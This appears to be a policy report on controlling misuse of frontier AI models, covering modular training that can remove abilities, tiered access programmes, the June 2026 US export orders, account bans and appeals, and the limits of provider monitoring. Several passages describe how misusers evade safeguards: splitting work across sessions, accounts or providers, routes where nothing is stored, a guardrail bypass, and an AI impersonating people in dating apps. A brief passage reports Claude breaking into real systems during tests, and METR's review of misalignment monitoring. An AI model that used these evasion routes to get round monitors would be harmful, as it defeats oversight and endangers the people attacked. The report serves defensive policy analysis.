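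Afterwards the provider can switch on the virology module for a vaccine laboratory and leave it off for everyone else.

The main experiment used a model with 800 million parameters. It trained on 16 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text, code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens on each of four restricted subjects. These were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a harmless but uncommon programming language that stood in for a company's private code.

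Roland and colleagues measured how well each version of the model predicted new text on a subject. They expressed this as a compute ratio, the fraction of an ordinary model's training that would produce equally good predictions. A score of 1 means that the version predicts the text as well as a fully trained ordinary model, and a score of 0 would mean that it has no knowledge of the subject left.

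The first test of GRAM used a small model trained on children's stories, with four story topics standing in for restricted subjects. GRAM scored 0.95 on topics meant to be kept, against 0.96 for data filtering. On one topic meant to be removed, GRAM scored 0.61 and filtering 0.65. The 800-million-parameter model also came close to filtering on both kinds of topic, with about a fifth of the computing needed to train five filtered models. The saving in computing grows with the number of subjects, because one training run with four modules provides all 16 on/off combinations, while filtering would need 16 runs.

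The researchers also tested unlearning, in which a developer trains a finished model to lose an ability. Unlearning seemed to work, but most of its effect disappeared when they tried to restore the lost abilities. GRAM resisted such attempts about as well as filtering did. However, the researchers assumed an adversary with limited resources, and they expect that a better-equipped one could partly restore abilities even in a filtered model.

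GRAM did better than filtering when only half the training text had labels, scoring 0.60 on subjects the model was supposed to lack, compared with 0.85 for filtered models. This matters because nobody could label all of a frontier model's training data correctly. Filtering treats an unlabelled virology paper as general text, so the model learns from it. GRAM probably does better because once a module has specialised in a subject, it also absorbs most of what the model learns from similar unlabelled text.

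Roland and colleagues trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. As the models grew, the filtered and GRAM versions fell further behind an ordinary model on the removed subjects and stayed close to it on the rest. This suggests the methods may also work on much larger models, although there was only one run at each of the two largest sizes, and one GRAM result at 5 billion parameters was well off the trend, which the researchers attributed to their settings.

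A score of 0.60 is still far from 0. Roland and colleagues suspect that in small models much of the score reflects general features of language, which any model learns, but they measured only how well the models predicted text, not whether they could carry out a harmful task. The cybersecurity module was trained on research papers, while ordinary code stayed in the core. Much of the skill an agent needs to break into networks may be programming skill, which would remain after the module was switched off. It is also unclear whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a model into a useful assistant. GRAM is promising for subjects that few customers need, such as advanced virology, but it has not yet been shown to remove an ability that overlaps with ordinary work.

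### When lawful and harmful requests are identical

No training method can teach a classifier that reads only the request to tell a security engineer from an extortionist when both ask the same question about a flaw in a login page. If the classifier blocks 80% of the criminals who ask this question, it also blocks 80% of the engineers.

Information about the customer can separate lawful requests from criminal ones. Suppose a provider receives a million such requests a month, 1% of them from criminals, and accounts in a trusted tier send 90% of the lawful requests but only 5% of the criminal ones. If the provider answers only that tier, it serves 891,000 lawful requests and 500 criminal ones. It blocks the other 9,500 criminal requests, along with 99,000 lawful ones from people who failed the vetting or never applied.

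The boundaries between tiers cause the same problem. Anthropic's lowest security tier lets users confirm that a vulnerability is real, but developing exploits requires the next tier up. Exploiting a flaw is often the surest way to confirm it, so wherever the company draws this line, some defenders will be able to do only part of their work.

### Who gets the restricted abilities

Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to the organisations in Project Glasswing, which grew to about 200 in June. Those added came from more than 15 countries and from industries such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic chose organisations whose software many others depend on, and estimates that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet security requirements before getting access.

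The Cyber Verification Program used to have a single level of access, which did not include the Mythos models. Since October it has had three tiers, all of which include them.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals that do security work | Organisations with teams that test defences by attacking them | Organisations authorised to test critical systems, such as power grids |
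| What it unlocks | Incident response, analysis of malicious software, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorised break-in tests, exploits and other offensive tools | Attack tests on critical infrastructure, research on the most severe techniques |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None, because Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

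In every tier, Anthropic prohibits extortion, mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, election interference and any request with stated malicious intent. Several of these prohibitions cover the purpose or result of an attack rather than the technique. A criminal who took over a tester's account could therefore request much the same break-in as the tester would, as long as he didn't mention that he planned to demand a ransom.

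Applicants for Red Team Access must supply evidence as well as identity documents. A company's own testing team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. A small testing firm can qualify with a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a recent report, contract or client reference. Approval covers only a member's own systems, and a firm needs a second approval to work for clients. Members must also let Anthropic keep records of their use, with some exceptions.

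A freelance tester cannot get access to the second tier, because individuals can apply only for Defense Access. The security engineer can confirm a vulnerability from her own account, but she needs an employer that has applied to run a full break-in test.

In biology, OpenAI has two levels of access, both for organisations. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* covers the company's mainline models, for work such as vaccine development, diagnostics and supervised teaching. Applicants have to show that the research fits their institution's mission. To address the risk from insiders, OpenAI also asks about background checks, channels for reporting misconduct and a named person who oversees use. Members must report any suspected misuse within 24 hours.

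OpenAI reserves GPT-Rosalind, a separate model for life-sciences research, for more advanced work. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, the company pays for selected developers to use it and has extended access to some US government and allied partners. Qualified applicants anywhere can apply. Early users include Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US government laboratory working on medical countermeasures, and Fourth Eon Biosecurity, which builds software to screen DNA orders. Fourth Eon's work is dual-use because software that recognises harmful DNA sequences by their function has to represent what makes them harmful, and someone trying to design one would want the same knowledge.

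The amateur biologist cannot apply for either level on his own. A community laboratory like Genspace might get access to the mainline models because it teaches and its directors already review projects. But it would have to adopt controls designed for companies and universities.

Google's Fairwind Program is for governments, healthcare providers, telecommunications companies and similar defenders. Google checks an organisation's security history and ethical record before admitting it, according to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*. Members may use the models to simulate attacks, take software apart to see how it works, and analyse malicious programs. They may give access only to their internal security teams, must track what employees do with it, and may not resell it.

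### What the public can use

On 30 September 2026 Google announced that it would temporarily withhold Gemini 4 Argon from the public to prevent hackers from misusing it. Only vetted security experts would get it at first, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. These experts received a version without cyber guardrails, as Zorz (2026) reports in *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws*.

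The restriction lasted 13 days. On 13 October Google opened Argon to subscribers of its Pro and Ultra plans and to developers who pay for use. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives the developers' price as $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, with both prices doubling after 30 November. Even the higher price is too low to deter anyone. Google also said it would admit hundreds more partners to Fairwind.

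In December 2026, members of the public can pay for Argon and for Anthropic's Fable models, the public counterparts of Mythos, with guardrails on. They cannot get the Mythos models, GPT-Rosalind, Google's specialised cyber models or the less restricted settings that OpenAI and others reserve for vetted defenders. The providers are mostly restricting certain versions of their models, while anyone can buy the general ability to write and repair software.

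This gating is weaker than it may appear. A criminal who wants Argon's unrestricted abilities can try to get past the public version's safeguards instead of stealing a secret model, because the public version contains much of what he needs. But the public gets the benefits of a frontier model within weeks, which withholding the whole model would prevent.

### The case for giving defenders access first

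The policy behind these programmes, often called differential access, is to shape who gets an ability so that defenders gain more from it than attackers do.

Advocates of differential access argue that restrictions alone can't keep strong cyber abilities from attackers for long. Attackers may steal a model, use a slightly less capable open-weight one, or build their own if they work for a government. A developer that refuses everyone in the meantime leaves defenders with weaker tools than attackers have. Companies following ordinary safety rules can make this mistake because they usually consider what harm an ability could do and seldom consider who would be safer with it.

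One proposal is to restrict access more tightly as an ability becomes more dangerous. A developer would promote low-risk tools widely, give riskier ones to vetted users under supervision, and deny access to the most dangerous ones by default, with exceptions for a few defenders. It would choose those defenders by how much others depend on them and how securely they can handle the tool.

These two tests can conflict. A small hospital is critical to its patients, but it may have one overworked computer technician and poor security, so a developer would hesitate to give it a powerful hacking agent. Extortionists also prefer this kind of victim. A trusted operator could keep the agent and test other organisations' networks on request. The hospital would get a list of weaknesses without controlling the model, though it would still need somebody to fix them.

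### Whether the head start leads to repaired software

A head start helps defenders only if they use it to fix flaws. The early Glasswing partners found 10,000 or more serious flaws, but there appears to be no public count of how many they have fixed. June's record number of disclosures shows only that the findings led to reports. Many partners use Mythos Preview to write patches and to check new software before release, which should help. But a patch protects a hospital only after the hospital installs it, and until then the published patch can show attackers where to look.

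Suppose defenders have found 10,000 flaws and can fix 1,000 a month. If attackers get an equally good model after six months, 4,000 flaws will still be open. With a head start of only 13 days, like the one for Argon, more than 9,500 would still be open. Fixing all of them at that rate would take a head start of ten months, but doubling the rate to 2,000 a month would get them all fixed within six. Anthropic is therefore right to plan to gradually shift its support from finding vulnerabilities to disclosing and fixing them.

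How long defenders keep their head start depends on whom they are racing. Anthropic's lead over other leading companies was short, and on one narrow measure it ended sooner than the company had expected. SC Media reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber scored 86.2% on a test of finding vulnerabilities in C and C++ code, ahead of a Mythos model. The OpenAI models that broke into the AI Security Institute's hardest test network are stronger evidence that the lead was short, since Mythos Preview had beaten only a much easier network in April.

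But Google restricts its cyber model, and the institute had switched off the safeguards on OpenAI's model. Those results show that Anthropic has lost its lead, but defenders may still be ahead of criminals. They will stay ahead until criminals can get a similar model without effective safeguards, which may take only months because of free downloadable models.

Another limitation is how many defenders benefit. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Even if only 200,000 do, the roughly 200 Glasswing partners are 0.1% of them. Many of the others use the partners' software, so the share of people protected is much higher, but no vendor's patch will fix a hospital's badly configured network. The October change to the Cyber Verification Program, which lets an individual with a paid plan apply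 to use a Mythos model, may therefore help most defenders more than Glasswing did.

### The restrictions of June 2026

For a few weeks in June 2026, the US government decided who could use some of the most capable models. Early that month, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up a framework for officials to vet the most advanced systems for up to 30 days before release. The framework was voluntary and unfinished.

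Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 a few days before 12 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has additional guardrails and was meant for everyone, according to Poireault's *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic’s Frontier AI Models* (2026). On the evening of Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

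Tom's Guide's *Anthropic 'abruptly disables' Fable 5 and Mythos 5 following US government order* reports that Anthropic could not apply a rule about nationality. The company therefore shut off both models for every customer, including Americans, and left its other models running. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order an escalation in the use of export controls and advised companies to consider whether they need to check users' nationality.

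Two weeks later, at the administration's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers the administration had approved. OpenAI did not name these customers, who numbered about 20, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). Hours after OpenAI's announcement on 26 June, Anthropic said the government would let it restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5, the version with more guardrails, remained unavailable. Because Mythos 5 went to a list of organisations and Fable 5 was for the public, this decision follows from a policy of trusting known customers more than safeguards, though it looked odd to critics.

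The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after a review of the national security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Access began to return the next day (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). The public had been without Fable 5 for nearly three weeks.

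### Reasons and objections

The government cited national security but published no details. Anthropic believed officials were responding to research on a way to bypass Fable's guardrails. The company said the demonstration it had seen found only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and that other public models could find them too.

There is a reasonable case for the government's caution. Anthropic itself had warned in the spring that its Mythos model was unusually good at finding flaws that hackers could exploit. It also had a commercial interest in concluding that its safeguards were adequate. If officials believed those safeguards had failed, a short suspension while they investigated was easier to reverse than a wave of attacks.

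However, the public evidence does not support so broad an order. Two days after the order, 54 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. According to Poireault, they argued that several other models, including the Chinese model Kimi 2.7, could already find insecure code, so the order took a good tool from defenders while their adversaries kept comparable ones. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook and one of the signatories, told reporters that almost nobody in the industry saw a factual basis for the order. Many of the signatories sell or use such tools, but they would also have to deal with the attacks.

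Nationality was a particularly poor basis for a gate. The order applied to a security engineer at a British hospital but would not have stopped an American extortionist. Foreign defenders who find flaws in widely used software also make American users safer. The order ended up affecting Americans too, because Anthropic had no other way to comply. To prepare for a similar order, a provider would have to collect proof of nationality from all its customers, including millions who will never ask for anything dangerous.

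### Who decides, and who can appeal

Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman who has co-written a bill to regulate AI, objected that the administration was deciding "company by company" who got the newest models. "No law. No process. No oversight," she said in a statement quoted by AsiaOne. OpenAI complied but said that such government approval should not become the long-term default. Their concern is partly about favouritism. Officials who choose 20 customers for a new model also choose which companies get ahead of their competitors, and a company that has criticised the government may wonder whether its criticism counts against it.

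Company programmes have a milder version of the same fault. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies, and OpenAI reserves the right to suspend a biology customer without a refund. Quick suspension makes sense while a provider investigates possible misuse, but a testing firm that has built its business on one tier could lose its income because of a mistake. Anthropic lets refused applicants try again after seven days, which helps those who sent the wrong document but does little for those who think the company misjudged them.

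If Anthropic refuses a defender, they can apply to Google or OpenAI, but a government can block access to all three. Competition gives applicants some protection against a company's bad decision, though it also lets a dishonest applicant try each provider in turn.

A fairer system could still be fast. A provider or agency could publish its criteria, give a reason for each refusal and let an outside reviewer with security expertise reconsider disputed cases. Emergency orders could expire after a fixed period unless officials presented evidence to a court, in private if necessary. Anthropic has published its criteria for Red Team Access, so it already meets the first of these conditions better than the government did in June.

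Since then the US government has set up a voluntary process for vetting the most powerful models before release, and Google gave it early access to Argon as part of Google's own phased release. Companies can decline, but the Commerce Department has already forced one company to withdraw two models within days of their release, so companies are now under more pressure to agree than the word "voluntary" suggests.

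## Monitoring what agents are used for

A customer's tier determines what their agent can do. The provider has to monitor use to learn what the customer does with the agent, and what the provider finds depends heavily on how much activity it examines together.

### How much to examine together

| What the provider examines | What this can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| One request | A plainly malicious demand | A harmful project made up of ordinary requests |
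| One session | A series of steps leading towards harm | Work that continues in another session |
| One account over time | A change in behaviour, or a departure from the declared purpose | Work spread over several accounts |
| Many accounts | Shared payment details, similar requests, coordinated timing | Work done with another company's models |
| Many providers | A project divided among competing services | Anything done on private hardware |

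Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* describes a check that screens single requests to Claude Fable 5 and can block a query about hacking, biology or chemistry and pass it to an older model. Anthropic says this happens in under 5% of sessions. Checks like this work less well on agents, because an agent's individual steps, such as listing files or comparing prices, look much the same whatever the goal.

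Several cases that Anthropic published in September 2026 would have been hard to recognise from single requests. A procurement manager in Moscow had Claude look up suppliers, ask for quotes and draft tender documents. Each request looked like office work, but together they formed a plan to get controlled goods to buyers who were probably in the Russian government and defence industry. The clearest evidence was in a few briefings to the manager's director, in which the openly stated aim was to avoid European trade controls.

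A group in northern Yemen used Claude Code to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of the group's requests. The group divided its work so that no single session showed what the group was building.

In a third case, the operators of more than 20 fake dating apps used Claude to impersonate the people users thought they were meeting. Claude sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks, under instructions that resembled those of an ordinary companion app. No single conversation showed that users were paying to talk to a machine they believed was a person. Even all the accounts on Claude together showed only part of the operation, because the operators used other companies' models for suggested replies and profile pictures.

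### From a flag to a ban

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes the company's six-step procedure: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share. Automated tools do much of the detecting, but tips from partners and public sources also lead to investigations.

Suppose a classifier flags a small software firm because its agent, which had only fixed bugs before, has begun probing a shop's network at night. A person then has to look at what happened. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, which sets the rules for its most capable models, no employee can read a business customer's stored conversations by default. A flag allows a small group of approved reviewers to open them, and each access is recorded in a log that the reviewers can't alter.

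The reviewer must next work out who is responsible. The firm's staff may be attacking the shop, or a thief may have the firm's API key, the code that lets its software use the account. Anthropic found that suspected members of the extortion group ShinyHunters stole such keys during break-ins and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. If the firm's key was stolen, cancelling it and telephoning the firm would stop the thief, while banning the firm would punish a victim.

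If the customer is responsible, the provider tries to ban every account it can link to them. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a group of Russian freelancers who were developing software for a swarm of attack drones. Eight of the nine had done only ordinary freelance work, so a provider that judged each account separately would have left the group with eight usable accounts. Anthropic lets banned customers appeal through a form, and those on consumer plans can still download their data.

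A ban may also come too late to undo the help an agent has given. By the time Anthropic acted against the Yemeni group, its members had built simulation software that works without Claude.

In the last two steps, Anthropic uses what its investigators learned. Guru and colleagues report that after studying 832 accounts banned for cyber misuse, Anthropic updated its classifiers and extended its probes, which look for signs of misuse in the model's internal activity. It also shares findings it considers relevant with governments and other companies. In the dating case, it told the AI companies whose models the operators had used, as well as Apple and Google, which run the app stores.

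### Why most flags are wrong

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when malicious accounts are rare. Suppose a detector flags 95% of malicious accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent ones. The table shows the results for a whole service and for a restricted tier, again with invented numbers.

| | Whole service | Restricted tier |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 10 million | 50,000 |
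| Malicious accounts | 100 | 10 |
| Malicious accounts flagged | 95 | 9.5 |
| Innocent accounts flagged | About 10,000 | About 50 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 0.9% | 16% |

If the provider banned every flagged account, it would ban about 105 innocent customers for each malicious one across the whole service, and about five for each malicious one in the restricted tier. On a service with ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, the same detector would wrongly flag about 1.2 million people.

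A flag is more likely to be correct in the tier because malicious accounts are 20 times as common there, 1 in 5,000 compared with 1 in 100,000. That could happen if people who want to do harm seek out the strongest abilities. Better vetting therefore makes a flag less likely to be correct. If identity checks kept out nine of the ten malicious accounts, fewer than 2% of flags would be correct.

The provider would still be much better off, because at half an hour each, checking 50 false alarms takes 25 hours and checking 10,000 takes 5,000. A gate therefore helps monitoring mainly by reducing the number of accounts that need close attention, so a few reviewers can look at every flag properly. The other 90 malicious customers remain outside the tier, where the provider has to rely more on the restrictions to limit what they can do.

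A second test also helps. Suppose the provider runs it on every flagged account across the service, and it keeps 95% of the malicious ones flagged and clears 99% of the innocent ones. About 90 malicious accounts and 100 innocent ones would remain, so nearly half the flags would be correct. This assumes that the two tests make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic. The security engineer's lawful work resembles an attack, so both tests would probably flag it.

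Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched its own records for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during tests. A first scan checked about 481 million transcripts for simple signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. Even at one minute each, people would have needed about 153,000 hours to read those 9.2 million. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and nothing else as serious.

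A provider's response to a flag should depend on how likely the flag is to be correct. A flag that is right 1% of the time can justify asking a customer to explain the work or confirm their identity, which Anthropic already asks of some flagged customers. A permanent ban would need further evidence. For a fast-moving attack, the provider might pause the agent first and ask afterwards, since a mistaken pause of an hour does little harm to most customers.

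### What the enforcement figures show

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, up from 1.45 million in the previous six months and 690,000 in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2026).

The increase in bans is poor evidence that either misuse or detection grew eightfold. The total includes bans for opening an account from an unsupported country and for breaking the terms of service. A reseller that replaces each banned account with a new one can generate thousands of bans without any more people being involved. The cyber study covered 832 accounts that Anthropic banned over about a year. That figure suggests that serious attacks account for a small share of all bans, though the study may not have included every ban for such attacks.

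The bans averaged about 63,000 a day. If each took ten minutes to review, Anthropic would have needed about 1,300 full-time reviewers, so software must have made most of the ban decisions.

Appeals provide some evidence of mistaken bans. Banned users filed 398,000 appeals in those six months, and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans, about 11% of those appealed. In the second half of 2024, it received 36,000 appeals and reversed 1,500 bans, about 4%. Either the bans have become less accurate or reviewers have become more willing to admit errors. The 42,000 reversals are less than 0.4% of all bans, but the true error rate is unknown because only about 3.5% of banned users appealed. Someone running a thousand fake accounts has little reason to appeal, and an honest customer may switch to a competitor instead.

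The clearest results concern child sexual abuse. Anthropic made 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the American clearing house for such cases, and 12,614 of them came from matching uploaded files with the digital fingerprints of known material. A classifier that looks for new material produced 2,018. Matching works well because a known image has a fixed fingerprint. An extortionist's instructions to an agent have no such fingerprint, so matching would be of little use for detecting them.

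None of these figures shows how much misuse went unnoticed. To show that, a provider would have to plant test accounts that behave like criminals' and publish how many its monitors caught. No major provider appears to publish such a result. Monitoring failures can last a long time. A commentary on Anthropic's latest risk assessment, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), points to an eleven-month gap in the classifiers for chemical and biological weapons that the company had not noticed earlier.

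Enforcement also costs providers revenue. Customers who broke Anthropic's rules brought in an estimated 5 to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026), which cites the company's filing for a share sale. Those rules cover much more than deliberate harm, but a provider that monitors more strictly still gives up income that a laxer competitor keeps.

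### METR's judgement

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published an outside assessment of Anthropic's monitoring in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its models was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of safeguards or training. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

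METR based its review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and METR says none of its conclusions changed. The review covers only misalignment, not misuse by customers. The detailed monitoring appendix in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes how the company monitors its internal use of Claude.

Even so, the finding is a reason to doubt customer monitoring. Anthropic knows who its internal users are, can keep every record of their use and has no contract with them that limits what it reads. Yet its first search for the break-ins during tests covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a set that turned out to have internet access. The company didn't find a January break-in until August, when it was gathering material for METR. Monitoring strangers should be harder, but Anthropic has had more practice at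 it and uses different tools, so METR's judgement can't be used to estimate how many criminals get through.

### What providers cannot see

Many businesses buy AI services on condition that the provider stores nothing, an arrangement called zero data retention. The provider can still check each request as it arrives. But once the provider has discarded a request, it can't compare that request with the customer's later ones.

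Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has required conversations with its Mythos-class models, which include Fable, to be stored for 30 days, even on other companies' cloud platforms. Its other models stay under the old terms, although almost all the misuse that Anthropic described in September involved them. Consumer accounts do not have this gap, because Anthropic already stored their conversations on every model.

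A 30-day retention period may also be too short. The operator who broke into nine Mexican government agencies was active for about seven weeks, so no 30-day window would have covered the whole campaign. Anthropic can keep flagged conversations for longer, but that helps only if the activity is flagged before the earliest conversations are deleted.

Banks, hospitals and law firms objected even to 30 days, because some have strict rules on who may see their data. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a compromise in which the customer can keep the records in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's software checks a rolling window of activity for signs of cyber or biological misuse and stolen passwords. It sends any flag to the customer, whose staff investigate. The Stack reports that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy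 a month earlier.

Sending flags to the customer's own security team suits a large bank, which has such a team and wants to know if a thief or a dishonest employee is using its account. It would fail with a company that exists to commit crimes, because the flags would go to the criminals. The arrangement therefore depends on careful screening of which customers qualify, and on security teams being willing to report their colleagues. Patterns that span two customers may also be harder to detect, since neither sees the other's flags.

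Until the system is ready, Anthropic lets eligible customers use some Fable models with nothing stored. In its *Cyber Verification Program*, it also lets organisations with an exemption work on their own systems with nothing stored. Only these organisations can currently join the program through Amazon's Bedrock platform, which doesn't yet support human review of flags. Some of the most powerful hacking tools are therefore available where the provider keeps the least information, and it has to rely on having chosen its customers well.

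Providers also can't fully monitor agents whose tools run on customers' own computers. The provider sees the commands the model proposes and whatever results the customer's software sends back, but it can't confirm what those commands did. If the security engineer's agent reports that it is testing a practice network, the provider can't independently check. Anthropic itself got this wrong in the tests where all four break-ins happened. Claude had been told it was in a simulation, but a wrong setting had connected it to the real internet.

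### Competitors who do not pool what they know

Suppose each provider investigates any account that triggers ten minor warnings in a month. A project that would trigger 24 warnings on one service might trigger only eight on each of three services, so no provider would investigate. DNA suppliers face the same problem when a customer splits an order among them, but an agent project can have far more parts, and each part is easier to move to another provider.

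Providers share information, but usually after one of them has found the problem. In the dating case, for example, Anthropic messaged the other companies after its own investigation. A routine system would need to compare warnings while they were still minor. Companies have reasons to hold back, because sharing the data could reveal who their customers are and might breach contracts that promise confidentiality.

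Providers would also have to be careful about what they shared. If they all acted on each other's unconfirmed flags, the 10,000 innocent customers in the earlier example could lose access to all the leading agents at once. Sharing only confirmed cases would avoid most of that harm, but would miss the project that never triggers more than eight warnings at any one provider. A reasonable compromise would be for a provider to ask whether others had seen the same payment card or stolen key, without sending any conversations, and to use a match only as grounds for a human review.

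### Rules for monitoring agents

Gardhouse and colleagues find that the EU's AI Act gives relatively little attention to malicious misuse. The code of practice for general-purpose models sets out extensive measures against it but is voluntary. Gardhouse and colleagues also describe a "many-hands problem" in which responsibility for an agent is divided among several companies. When a small software firm sells an agent built on a large developer's model, the developer sees the requests but may not know who the customer is, and the firm that does know may have nobody able to investigate.

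They also argue that occasional checks by regulators don't suit systems that act continuously. An annual inspection can show whether a provider has a monitoring team, but it can't interrupt an attack that takes an agent 15 hours. A regulator without constant access would have to rely on the provider to intervene in time, and could at best examine afterwards how quickly the provider acted.

Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, sees a related gap in laws that base duties on the computing power used to train a model. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, but this threshold does not account for how much computing power people use to run the model, or what they use it for. Ansari lists 20 controls that could apply when models are run, divided among monitoring, verification and enforcement, and judges that 15 already have a technical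 basis in commercial use.

That count doesn't mean three-quarters of the problem is solved, because a control gets the top rating if a major provider runs the underlying technology, even if nobody has shown that it works well enough to enforce a law. The ratings also assume a cooperative company and a user of low or medium ability. None of the 20 is adequate against a state that runs the service itself. Ansari made the ratings alone. A second person repeated seven of them, agreed on five and was one step more cautious on the other two. The overall picture seems sound, but these conditions matter more than the exact count.

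Attaching a record to the work itself is one way to keep evidence when work passes between companies. *Verifiable Audit Trails for AI-Enabled Biological Design Tools* (Berke, Kilian and colleagues, RAND, 2026) proposes this for software that designs biological sequences. At present, a company that receives an order for an unfamiliar sequence can't easily tell how or why someone designed it.

Their proposal combines three established techniques. Each entry in the record contains a short code calculated from the entry before it, so changing one entry breaks the match with every later entry. A secret key in the computer's hardware signs the entries, tying them to that machine. The record then goes into a log that accepts additions but no deletions. If the amateur biologist designed a protein in three different programs, the DNA supplier could check the whole history before accepting his order.

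The record would prove that nobody had altered it later, but not that the biologist had stated his purpose truthfully. Someone could also use software that keeps no record, so a missing record would be grounds for suspicion only once most honest buyers had one. Berke and colleagues regard the technology as mature and expect more trouble from three other obstacles: nobody is in charge of the shared system, the burden would fall unevenly on researchers, and few institutions have the staff to read the records. They recommend deciding who would govern the system before spending more on the technology, while DNA suppliers test it voluntarily.

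The shortage of people to read the records would be worse for general-purpose agents, which produce far more of them than design software does. An audit trail is probably most useful after a user has been flagged or an attack has occurred, when an investigator knows whose history to examine.

### Privacy

Monitoring requires a company to keep and search what people tell their agents, which can include medical worries, legal advice and an employer's secrets. Monitoring may also make that material easier for governments to obtain. Forrester calls safety monitoring and potential government visibility "now adjacent concepts".

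Monitoring can affect people who are not the provider's customers. Anthropic discovered that the Chinese company Moonshot was secretly passing its own users' requests to Claude. One engineer who believed he was using Moonshot's model had exposed internal code and working passwords from several Chinese companies. Anthropic found this while investigating Moonshot and published a description without naming him. He had never agreed to Anthropic's terms, and no privacy setting could have protected him.

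Some methods reveal much less about individual users. Software can remove names, group a month's conversations by topic and show staff only the topics that involve at least 1,000 accounts. Staff could then notice a new kind of fraud spreading across the service without reading anybody's conversation, which would help the provider decide what its detectors should look for. But they would not see the extortionist, who works alone, because the method deliberately hides individuals. The provider needs another method to find people like that.

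The other approach is to let staff read only what the software has flagged, as Anthropic does. This protects nearly everyone's privacy. In the earlier example, staff would never read the conversations of more than 99.8% of the 10 million customers. But of the roughly 10,100 people whose conversations they did read, about 10,000 would be innocent. Groups such as security researchers, biologists and reporters who write about crime would be wrongly flagged far more often than others.

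A restricted tier reduces both this intrusion and the workload. Closely monitoring 50,000 people who applied for access to dangerous abilities and knew the conditions is easier to defend than doing the same to everyone who pays $20 a month. For ordinary customers, a provider could store less data, keep a brief risk score after deleting each conversation, and open the text only when there are several warning signs. The scores would help detect misuse that develops too slowly to be caught under a 30-day limit, but customers would find it hard to challenge a score once the provider had deleted the conversations it was based on.

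Outsiders could better judge the balance between privacy and catching misuse if providers published how many customers had conversations opened by staff, and how many of those customers turned out to be misusing the service. Anthropic's enforcement figures include neither number.

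## Downloadable models and the limits of controls at the provider

A provider can check, restrict and monitor only its own customers. If it closes an extortionist's account, the extortionist can download an open-weight model and carry on. Critics therefore object that if an equally capable model is free to download, provider controls burden honest users and stop nobody. A security engineer, for example, must show her passport, wait for approval and let the provider keep her records.

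The objection depends on the assumptions that a downloadable model does the harmful task as well as a hosted one, that attackers can run it and get past its safeguards, and that people turned away by a provider switch to it. Each assumption can be partly true. In the earlier invented example, 10,000 people a year attempt an attack and 100 succeed. Suppose controls turn away 8,000 of them. Half of those give up, and the other half switch to a downloaded model that succeeds half as often. Of the 2,000 who stay on hosted models, 20 succeed, and of the 4,000 who switch, another 20 succeed, so the total falls from 100 to 40. It would stay at 100 only if all 8,000 switched to an equally good model.

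### How far open models lag

*Open-weight models*, a collection of Epoch AI's estimates, reports that these models lag further behind closed ones in hacking than in general ability. In October 2026 the best open-weight model at cyber tasks, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed about as well as the best closed models of 6 to 7 months earlier. Across all abilities, Epoch AI put the average lag at four months in May, a gap about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Stewart notes that this gap had widened slightly since October 2025.

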